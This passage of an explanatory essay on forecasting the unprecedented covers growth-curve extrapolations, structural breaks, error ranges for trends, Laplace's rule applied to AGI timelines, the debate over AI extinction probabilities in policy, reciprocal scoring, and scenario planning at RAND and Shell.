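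Roodman fitted his model to estimates of world production since 10,000 BCE. In half of the futures it generated, production reached infinity by 2047. He also fitted the model to the data up to various past dates and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than nearly all of the forecasts, and recent growth has been slower than most of them. Roodman took the forecasts of infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests and could either explode or collapse, though he didn't believe production would actually become infinite. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the model could generate both explosions and collapses.

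Hanson's model covers two million years and Roodman's covers twelve thousand, but both rest on less evidence than those spans might suggest. Hardly anyone measured production before the nineteenth century. For earlier periods, economists mostly multiply a guess at population by a guess at income per person, which they assume stayed near subsistence. Both models therefore depend on the kind of population figures that von Foerster used. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues that such figures are unreliable.

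Errors in population estimates affect growth rates more than totals. Published estimates of the world's population range from about 350 to 400 million for 1400, and from 430 to 500 million for 1500. Annual growth over the century was 0.07% if we use the highest figure for 1400 and the lowest for 1500, but five times as much, 0.36%, if we use the lowest for 1400 and the highest for 1500. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to show whether growth was speeding up in the Middle Ages.

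Ben Garfinkel made a related objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that the data don't show steady acceleration between the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and fit two separate jumps at least as well. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was roughly exponential at first, then gradually accelerated, and followed von Foerster's kind of curve only after about 1700. That curve would reach infinity in 2030, so the date predicted in 1960 was a good summary of the previous 250 years but not of the previous two thousand.

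What to expect next depends on why the acceleration stopped. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that more people meant more inventors, whose inventions fed more people, until greater wealth stopped leading to more children. If machines could do research, money could buy more researchers and restart the loop. This is the main reason some people take the old curves seriously as a guide to AI. However, the argument then depends on machines being able to do research, which population estimates from the Middle Ages can't show.

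### What a break does to a forecast

Economists have studied forecasts across breaks more closely than anyone, because their own forecasts fail so often. A structural break is a point when the process that generates a data series changes. In two books published in 1998 and 1999, the British econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry found that the breaks that damage forecasts most are shifts in the average level to which a series returns.

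Suppose unemployment has averaged 5% for decades, and half of any gap from 5% closes each year. A forecaster has learned both facts. Then something changes the average to 9%, and unemployment climbs towards it, closing half of the remaining gap each year as before. The table compares the forecaster's model with the rule that next year will be the same as this year.

| Year after the shift | Unemployment | Model's forecast | Model's error | No-change forecast | No-change error |
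|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 2 | 5% | 2 |
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 2 | 7% | 1 |
| 3 | 8.5% | 6.5% | 2 | 8% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8.75% | 6.75% | 2 | 8.5% | 0.25 |

Neither method predicts the shift. But the model keeps forecasting that unemployment will fall back towards 5%, so it makes the same two-point error every year until somebody corrects it. The cruder rule recovers because it doesn't assume a normal level of unemployment. A simple baseline can therefore forecast better than a good model after a break, even though the model would do better in ordinary times.

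Other breaks harm forecasts much less. Suppose unemployment is at its usual 5% and only the speed of adjustment changes, so that any gap from 5% shrinks by a quarter each year instead of a half. The model still forecasts 5% and is right on average.

Clements and Hendry recommended methods that adapt quickly after a shift. But a forecaster who always starts from the latest figure will carry every random blip into the next forecast. These methods also can't adapt until new data arrive. A rule that is corrected once a year works well for unemployment, but it would be useless in Hanson's fourth mode, where the economy might have doubled several times before the first annual figures came out.

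### When people respond to the rules

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people decide what to do partly by guessing what the government will do. If the government changes its policy, people change their behaviour, and a relationship that held under the old policy may disappear just when somebody tries to use it. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

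The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low in years when prices rose quickly, and some economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and unemployment is 5% when inflation matches their expectations and falls by half a point for every point of inflation above them. If the government lets inflation rise to 6%, unemployment falls to 3%. After a few years people expect 6% and demand wages to match, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9% and unemployment of 8.5%, a combination that the old relationship practically ruled out.

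Lucas's remedy was to model things that a change of policy doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them. This is sound advice, but it's hard to know which things qualify. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the articles that had cited Lucas and found very little direct evidence that the problem had undermined particular economic models. So Lucas identified a way that a relationship can fail, but didn't show that most relationships will.

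It matters for the unknowability claim because greater-than-human minds would change preferences and technology. An economic model that treats human preferences as fixed could still hold after a new tax law, but it would be much less likely to hold if agents with different preferences arrived and made most of the decisions.

### How wide the range should be

When no break occurs, a forecaster can calculate how far to trust a trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a fixed amount each year, with a random shock added. They then made forecasts from past dates, using only data from the preceding years, and checked the errors. The errors for very different technologies and time spans followed nearly the same distribution.

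In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the trend. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, which pile up year by year. The second comes from having misjudged the trend. A small error in the slope grows in proportion to τ, so its square grows with τ².

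Suppose a solar panel costs $100, its cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 30 years (0.10 on the logarithmic scale), and σ is 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 100 × e^(−1), or about $37. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/30) = 0.30, and its square root is 0.55. The range that should contain the true cost 95% of the time runs from $13 to $108. So even after 30 years of steady decline, a forecaster can't quite rule out the panel costing more in a decade than it does now. With only five years of data, the variance is 0.675 and the range runs from $7 to $184.

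These ranges are wide, but the trend is still worth using. A forecast of no change adds an error of 0.10 for every year ahead, on top of the same future shocks. Comparing the two formulas shows that the trend forecast is more accurate whenever the true yearly decline is larger than σ/√*m*, which here is 0.027. That condition doesn't depend on τ, so if the process never changes, the trend forecast beats the no-change forecast at any number of years ahead, and the prediction horizon within this model is infinite. Only a break in the process can limit the horizon, and the formula doesn't allow for one.

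The test also makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are, because long price records exist mainly for technologies that people kept making. Using a second method gives little protection against error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this kind of extrapolation with Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced instead of from the date. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

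Forecasters who leave out the second term can be badly overconfident. Earthquakes struck Parkfield in California in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. Pielke recalls that seismologists gave a 95% probability to another within a period that ended in 1993, but the next one came in 2004. The five gaps are 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, and the usual formula for predicting the next value from so few numbers gives a 95% range from 1966 to 2010. The seismologists had reached their narrower range by treating the early earthquake of 1934 as an exception.

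### How often do trends jump?

AI Impacts collected records for 37 technological trends, such as the longest bridge and the fastest crossing of the Atlantic, to find out how often progress breaks suddenly with its past rate. Its researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the record bridge length had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat the trend by 500 metres, the jump would be 100 years.

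By 2020 they had found ten events that clearly caused jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress, in about a third of the trends. These events include the launch in 1858 of the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, and the discovery in 1987 of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. The first atomic bombs caused the largest jump, equal to thousands of years of earlier progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

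A third is too high an estimate for an ordinary trend, because the researchers looked for technologies in which they or their readers suspected a jump. The figure also covers the entire history of each trend, in some cases thousands of years. The chance that a given trend will jump in a given decade must be much smaller. But records from before modern times are sparse, so some jumps may be missing.

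These breaks had different causes. The *Great Eastern* required no new discovery, only a decision by its designer and investors to build a much bigger ship. It lost money, and no one built a larger one for about forty years. The superconductor and the bomb depended on new physics. A forecaster who looks only at the record can't tell these cases apart beforehand, but one who asks what limits the record may be able to. If the limit is money or ambition, somebody can remove it in a few years.

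A jump on one measure may also not show up on another. The same researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar from atomic weapons, because the early bombs were so expensive. People who disagree about whether a technology will arrive suddenly may just be using different measures.

### Warming before anyone could see it

Climate models provide the best record of forecasts for conditions outside past experience. When scientists published the first of them around 1970, the world's average temperature had been flat or slightly falling for about thirty years, so anyone who extrapolated the trend would have forecast no warming. The modellers forecast warming because people were adding carbon dioxide to the air, and laboratory measurements since the nineteenth century had shown that it absorbs heat radiation.

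In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 climate projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed each one's publication. Ten agreed with the observed warming to within the margin of error.

Hausfather and his colleagues then made a second comparison, because a projection combines a guess about how much people will emit with a calculation of how the climate will respond. Suppose a modeller calculates half a degree of warming for each unit of extra heating and expects 0.6 units per decade, which gives a projection of 0.3 degrees per decade. If people emit less than expected and the extra heating is only 0.4 units, the world will warm by 0.2 degrees. The projection will be 50% too high, although the calculation was right. When they allowed for differences between expected and actual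 heating, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations.

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection. The middle of its three scenarios overstated warming over the next three decades by about half, mostly because gases such as methane and the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators increased much less than Hansen had assumed. Governments had agreed to restrict chlorofluorocarbons in 1987. The physics in the forecast held up despite the wrong assumptions about people's decisions.

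A planner needs both parts, so the score that matters in practice is lower than 14 out of 17. The test also covered only the average global temperature, and the models are much less reliable about rainfall in a particular region. Success at predicting about one degree of warming doesn't guarantee success at five degrees, where ice sheets and forests might respond in ways that have no modern precedent.

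Even so, these climate models forecast average temperatures over many years in a way that no trend could have. The limit on daily weather forecasts doesn't apply, because these averages depend mainly on how much energy enters and leaves the planet, and hardly at all on today's exact winds.

### Mechanisms with separate parts

Von Foerster, Ricardo and Malthus based their forecasts on causes, not just curves, and still failed. Their forecasts differed from those of climate modellers in how they knew about the causes. Von Foerster inferred the effect of cooperation from the same population curve he wanted to explain, so the good fit was no evidence for his explanation. Climate modellers could measure how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation without using the temperature record.

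Climate models also got an unplanned test, of a kind nobody could run on a theory of all human history. Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991 and threw up enough particles to dim sunlight around the world. Within months, Hansen's group published a forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree by late 1992 and then recover. The cooling came roughly on schedule and was roughly that size.

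Breaking a forecast into parts also exposes impossible assumptions. For 2020, von Foerster's formula requires the population to grow by 14.4% in a year. Women between 15 and 49 make up about a quarter of the population, so even if nobody died, each of them would have had to give birth every 21 months. For 2025 the formula requires 53% growth, or more than two births per woman per year. A demographer in 1960 could have worked out in a few minutes that the curve had to fail some years before doomsday, though not when growth would slow.

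Conventional demographers forecast population from its separate parts, starting with the number of people of each age, subtracting expected deaths and adding expected births. In 1958 the United Nations used this method to forecast 6.28 billion people for 2000, less than 2% above the true figure. This accuracy was partly luck, because the forecast underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s and later errors offset the shortfall. A table from the FAO, the UN's food agency, put the population of 2020 at 8.29 billion, about 5% too high. Over a decade or two, the number of people already alive limits the errors in such forecasts.

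A forecast with separate parts still fails if a part its author assumed was fixed turns out to change. Ricardo assumed the supply of land was fixed, but coal made that supply matter much less. So it helps to ask what could change each part. Nobody, however clever, can change how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, but people can change how much of it they emit, how many children they have and what inflation they expect, sometimes within a few years.

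Greater-than-human intelligence would change many things that forecasters now treat as fixed, including the number of researchers and how fast they work. Forecasts that extend economic trends dependent on human researchers could then fail, as Ricardo's forecast of farm profits did. Forecasts based on physical limits, which Nielsen proposed in 1998, would be much more reliable.

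## How can a probability be given to something that has never happened?

If an event has never happened, its past frequency is zero, and a forecaster who relied on that alone would have to call it impossible. The rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this problem. If something has happened on *s* of *n* occasions, the rule gives it a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next one.

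Laplace assumed that an event has the same chance on every occasion and that, before any observations, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The resulting rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), he applied it to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and the sun had risen on all of them, so the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise again tomorrow. The rule is meant for people who know only the count, and Laplace added that the odds are incomparably better for anyone who understands why the sun rises.

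Tom Davidson applied Laplace's rule to AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked when somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and as cheaply. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule therefore gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance that nobody builds AGI in the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

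That figure depends on when the counting starts. If serious attempts began in 2000, when computers about as powerful as the brain first became affordable, there had been 20 failures and the figure is 43%. If they began with the Industrial Revolution in 1800, it is 7%.

The probability can also depend on how the forecaster divides up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One seismologist counts the decade as a single failure and gives the next decade a 1/3 chance of an earthquake. Her assistant counts ten yearly failures and gets 10/21, or 48%. As the periods get shorter, the probability approaches 50%.

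Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance that it will happen in the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*), whatever the unit of time. For AGI this is 16/80, again 20%. To get this formula, they had to add an imaginary success, as Laplace did. They wanted a starting assumption that treats all units of time alike, but with no events on record, that assumption alone leads to the absurd conclusion that the event will never happen. They warn that the formula is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

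### Semi-informative priors

There usually are such reasons. Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. A forecaster who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 years of failure.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/*k*, which the forecaster chooses by looking at similar projects. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

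1/(*k* + *n*)

This is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success in *k* imaginary trials, and Laplace's rule is the case where *k* = 2. The yearly chances of failure cancel as before, so the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1). He called the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability someone holds before considering particular evidence, and this one is based on a little general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI works.

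| First-trial probability | Even chance of success within | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance in the next 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

A forecaster who starts with a lower first-trial probability learns less from each failure. Someone who starts at 1/2 drops to 1/66 after 64 years without success, while someone who starts at 1/300 drops only to 1/364. So the failure to build AGI by 2020 was weak evidence that it was still far off. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have expected, before the research began, that it would take centuries.

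A forecaster can choose *k* by asking how many years of work would give an even chance of success, without imagining a "first trial" at AGI. A commenter under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a post explaining the method, called it useless because nobody can say what that trial would be, but this is a fair complaint only about the vocabulary. Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances than his formula at first, but after a few decades the results were within a factor of two of each other.

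What counts as a trial matters more. If progress depends on the amount of research rather than time, years with more researchers should count for more. Davidson's central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researchers' years of work, and to 15% when he counted growth in the computing power used to train AI systems, because he expected both to grow quickly. He settled on about 8%, and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

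The formula leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which is most of what a forecaster in 2026 would want to consider. Davidson meant it as a starting point that people would adjust using such evidence.

The event might also be impossible. Laplace's rule gives "never" a probability of zero because it assumes that the event will happen if people wait long enough. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes a correction that the biologist Haldane proposed. It amounts to putting half of one's initial belief on "never" and treating the other half as Laplace did. The chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2)², which for AGI in 2021 would have been 1 in 4,356.

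Over 16 years, Haldane's version gives a chance of about 0.3%, compared with Laplace's 20%. The drop is large because half of the prior follows Laplace's rule, which makes early success likely, so 64 failures count heavily against that half. Allowing for "never" lowers the chance less when the prior makes early success less likely. With *k* = 300 and 10% on "never", the chance falls only from 4.2% to 3.7%.

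### Which cases count as similar

To choose *k*, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of the new one. Psychologists call this method the outside view because it ignores the details of the case at hand.

Every event belongs to many classes, and these classes imply different probabilities. Tetlock's example is the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could have treated an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. An exit would have fit all three classes, and a forecaster couldn't choose between them from past frequencies alone.

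The choice of reference class is even wider for greater-than-human intelligence. One person compares it to earlier inventions, which people mostly learned to live with. Another compares it to the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other species. A third points to prophecies of the end of the world, all of which have failed so far, and a fourth to the jumps between Hanson's growth modes. Critics call this exchange "reference class tennis" because each person can always respond with another class, so nobody can win the argument.

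Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, thinks the term "outside view" makes such arguments worse. His post *Taboo "Outside View"* opens with a claim that anyone trying to understand a sudden rise of AGI must use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen many. After reading the research on superforecasters, he had encouraged people to use the outside view more, but he now complains that they also apply the term to extending a trend, deferring to experts, or dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. Studies showing that forecasters do better when they count similar cases don't support those other habits.

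He recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the method instead. That's good advice for arguments about AI. But one reader objected that misuse is a poor reason to give up a word, and that remembering to take the outside view often improved his own forecasts.

Forecasters don't have to agree on one reference class, because they can weight several. Davidson used four to estimate the chance of building AGI in a given year. The first was a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, in a median of 75 years. He drew a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 from it, and was cautious because the list contains only successes. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. The rarity of inventions that transformed all of society suggested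 a figure below 1/130. He also reasoned that scientists were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020 and would probably not finish even one within ten years, which suggested a figure below 1/100. He thought all four arguments were fairly weak.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/50, 1/300 and 1/1,000. The average chance of success over the next 16 years is then 6.0%. But the past 64 years of failure had a probability of 43% under the first value, 82% under the second and 94% under the third, so the forecaster should now give the first less weight. Multiplying each weight by its corresponding probability and rescaling gives new weights of 20%, 37% and 43%, and the average falls to 4.7%.

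The initial weights are still subjective, and Davidson set his by intuition. Someone who wants a high answer can also add a class that provides one. But weighting limits disagreement, because anyone who accepts these three classes gets a figure between 1.5% and 12%, whatever weights they choose. Anyone who wants a figure outside that range has to name and defend another class.

### Are the numbers good enough for governments?

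The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that no such method can justify a probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they don't object to people making these forecasts for their own use, but they do object to governments relying on them. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that it can't do so with a number that has no method behind it.

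They consider three ways of justifying a probability. The first is to use past cases, as a car insurer does, but they find none that resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers do something like this for asteroids, estimating how often large ones hit the Earth from the record of thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

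The economist Frank Knight had drawn nearly the same distinctions in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He wrote that we can calculate the chances of a die roll from the die's shape, and the chances of a fire from insurance records. But a manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory faces a situation so unlike others that there is no valid way to group it with them. Knight called the measurable kinds "risk" and the last kind "uncertainty", which economists now call "Knightian uncertainty".

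Evidence about small harms doesn't necessarily help with estimating the largest ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from the record of deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to today's technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

One standard answer to Knight, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in the 1920s, is that people reveal probabilities by what they do. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is more than 1%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody there has estimated it. This shows that governments can't avoid taking a position on the risk, but it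 doesn't justify the position they take.

A product manager at Metaculus gave a more practical argument for probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. When people state their beliefs about AI progress as probabilities, others can later check who tends to be right, and the numbers can be used alongside scenarios and descriptions in words. This helps with forecasts that will resolve soon, but nobody could check a forecast of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such short-term forecasts, and recommend forecasting AI's economic effects, for example.

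Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions is no evidence of a forecaster's skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster is clearly worse, but they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show the difference. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

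That goes too far, because a scorer can look at the low forecasts separately. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events and 1% is right, about five should happen, and the probability that none do is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. So 500 questions would be enough to expose the exaggeration. The stronger part of their argument is that accuracy on 500 rare events of a familiar kind is still weak evidence of accuracy on human extinction.

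One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, the two can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or that restrictions would increase the risk. Yet they claim both. Their defence is that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but people who think inaction could kill them may reasonably reject it, and no theory of probability will settle that disagreement.

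Another reader asked what these probabilities are meant to assume about efforts to prevent the disaster. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit us if nobody tries to deflect it. Estimates for AI have no such clear starting point, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Two experts who both say 5% may therefore disagree about the danger, if one expects much better precautions than the other.

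### Giving a range

A forecaster who can't defend a single number can give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers ask experts for more than a single best guess.

Betting gives the range a definite meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens. Someone whose probability is exactly 5% would buy it for anything less than $5 and sell it for anything more. Someone whose range is 1.5% to 9% would buy below $1.50, sell above $9, and do nothing at prices in between.

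When people don't know the odds, they often act as if they had a range of probabilities in mind rather than a single one. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather win a prize for drawing red than for drawing black, which suggests that they think black has a probability below 1/3. But they would also rather win for "black or yellow" than for "red or yellow", which suggests that they think it is above 1/3. No single probability for black fits both choices, but a range around 1/3 does if people judge each bet by its worst case.

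Evidence can narrow a range of probabilities. If the first-trial probability is between 1/1,000 and 1/100, the top of the range is ten times the bottom. After 64 years without the event, the chance for the next year is between 1/1,064 and 1/164, and the top is about six and a half times the bottom. After 10,000 such years, the two ends would be nearly equal. But the forecaster has to rule out some first-trial probabilities at the start. A forecaster who allows every one, however small, will always have a range that starts at zero, even after the event has happened several times.

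A range of probabilities may also be too wide to settle a decision. If the safety measure costs $1 billion, every probability between 1.5% and 9% justifies buying it. If it costs $5 billion, it is worth buying only if the chance of disaster exceeds 5%, and the range includes values above and below that. The government then needs another rule, such as choosing the plan that does tolerably well at both ends of the range.

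The ends of the range are also judgements, and a critic can question the upper limit of 9% just as they can question an estimate of 5%. But it is often easier to defend the claim that a probability is below 9% than that it is exactly 5%, and a government may only need to know that it is below 9%.

### Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

Forecasters usually work harder when they know they will be scored, but it is difficult to score a forecast if the answer won't come until 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring people by how well they predict each other's forecasts. An organiser divides good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast.

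Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may all settle on an answer that took little effort. Suppose three people have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick web search, or all research the question carefully and arrive at 500 million. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does careful research, and believe that such research leads everyone to the same figure, the other two can win only by doing it too.

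Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 volunteers to three groups. The first group could win money for accuracy, the second could win money for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

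| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Reward for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both rewards improved the forecasts. The two did not differ significantly for central forecasts, but volunteers paid for accuracy did slightly better across the full range. So the method worked nearly as well as ordinary scoring on questions less than four weeks ahead, where anyone could look up recent figures. It hasn't had a comparable test on questions decades ahead.

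For a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid-19 and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. A forecast of deaths "if the government requires masks" can mislead, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking what would happen if the policy began at once and nothing else changed.

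The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined forecasts of deaths were too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. About 379,000 people died in 2020, and another 317,000 in 2021 by late September. The teams also thought that a strict three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, though most of the orders they studied were less strict. Both teams had read the same research, so any mistakes in it could have affected both sets of forecasts.

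Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method works for extinction from AI. It assumes that harder work brings forecasters closer to the truth, and there may be too little evidence for that. It also assumes that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say, but they can now look up the published medians from the 2022 tournament. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more modest case for this kind of scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They expect it to save a massive number of lives even if it improves forecasts only slightly, and only for the next one to five years.

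The method also puts anyone who sees something that others have missed at a disadvantage. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because a useful fact is then likely to reach both teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. That works for facts that anyone could look up, but not for an unpopular idea. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded Szilard for predicting other physicists' doubts about his chain reaction instead of giving his own opinion.

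## How do planners act when they trust no single forecast?

Governments and companies often have to act before anyone can give them a probability they trust, or even a range narrow enough to base a decision on. They can still imagine several futures, look for a policy that works in most of them, and decide which early signs to watch for.

### Scenarios at RAND and Shell

Herman Kahn worked this way at RAND in the 1950s, years before he published his hundred predictions for 2000. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he wrote imaginary accounts of how one might start, spread and end. When officers doubted him, he reportedly pointed out that they had no experience of nuclear war either. He called his accounts "scenarios", a word he borrowed from film-making.

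*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes how groups now write scenarios. A group starts from a decision, such as whether to build a factory. It lists outside forces that could affect the outcome and picks those that matter most and are hardest to predict, such as interest rates or a rival's plans. It combines these forces in different ways to produce three or four futures. The group then writes a story about each future, gives it a memorable name, and checks how the decision would turn out in each. Some groups also choose early signs that would show which story is coming true.

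The most famous success is Shell's. In 1972 Pierre Wack, who led the oil company's scenario team, told its directors that cheap oil could continue only if several unlikely things happened together. Some exporting countries already earned more than they could spend, so they had reason to leave oil in the ground. In October 1973 Arab exporters cut production during a war with Israel, and by January oil prices had roughly quadrupled. According to the usual story, Shell stopped expanding its refineries sooner than its rivals and rose from one of the weakest big oil companies to one of the strongest.

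The scenarios' contribution is open to doubt. The best-known account is Wack's own, from 1985, and even he wrote that they had failed to change behaviour in much of the company. James Akins, an American diplomat, also warned of an oil crisis, in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973, without using scenarios, so Shell may simply have had a good forecast. Lempert and colleagues credit scenarios with Shell's quick response to a fall in oil prices in the 1980s, but their source is a book by Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario team.

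### Do scenarios improve judgement?

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more likely, but it often makes it more believable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), even though a break in relations must be at least as likely as a break and an invasion together.

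Just imagining an event can have a similar effect. John Carroll found in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought his victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

Experts have this problem too. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They raised their estimates for so many possibilities that the probabilities added up to well over 100%. His foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their estimates more than his hedgehogs did, probably because they found it easier to imagine many outcomes.

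Scenarios can also reduce overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. The experiments suggest using scenarios to find possibilities, then estimating their probabilities separately and checking that they add up to 100%. The experiments don't show whether companies that use scenarios make better decisions.

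### Vinge's two futures

Vinge also used scenarios, although he thought the world after superhuman intelligence was unknowable. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined that nobody ever learns to write software that makes full use of powerful computers. Large projects fail more and more spectacularly, so customers stop paying for faster chips and manufacturers stop developing them, even though physics would allow further progress. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and then sketched three longer futures: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and repeated cycles of collapse and recovery. He found the cycles much more plausible than the golden age.

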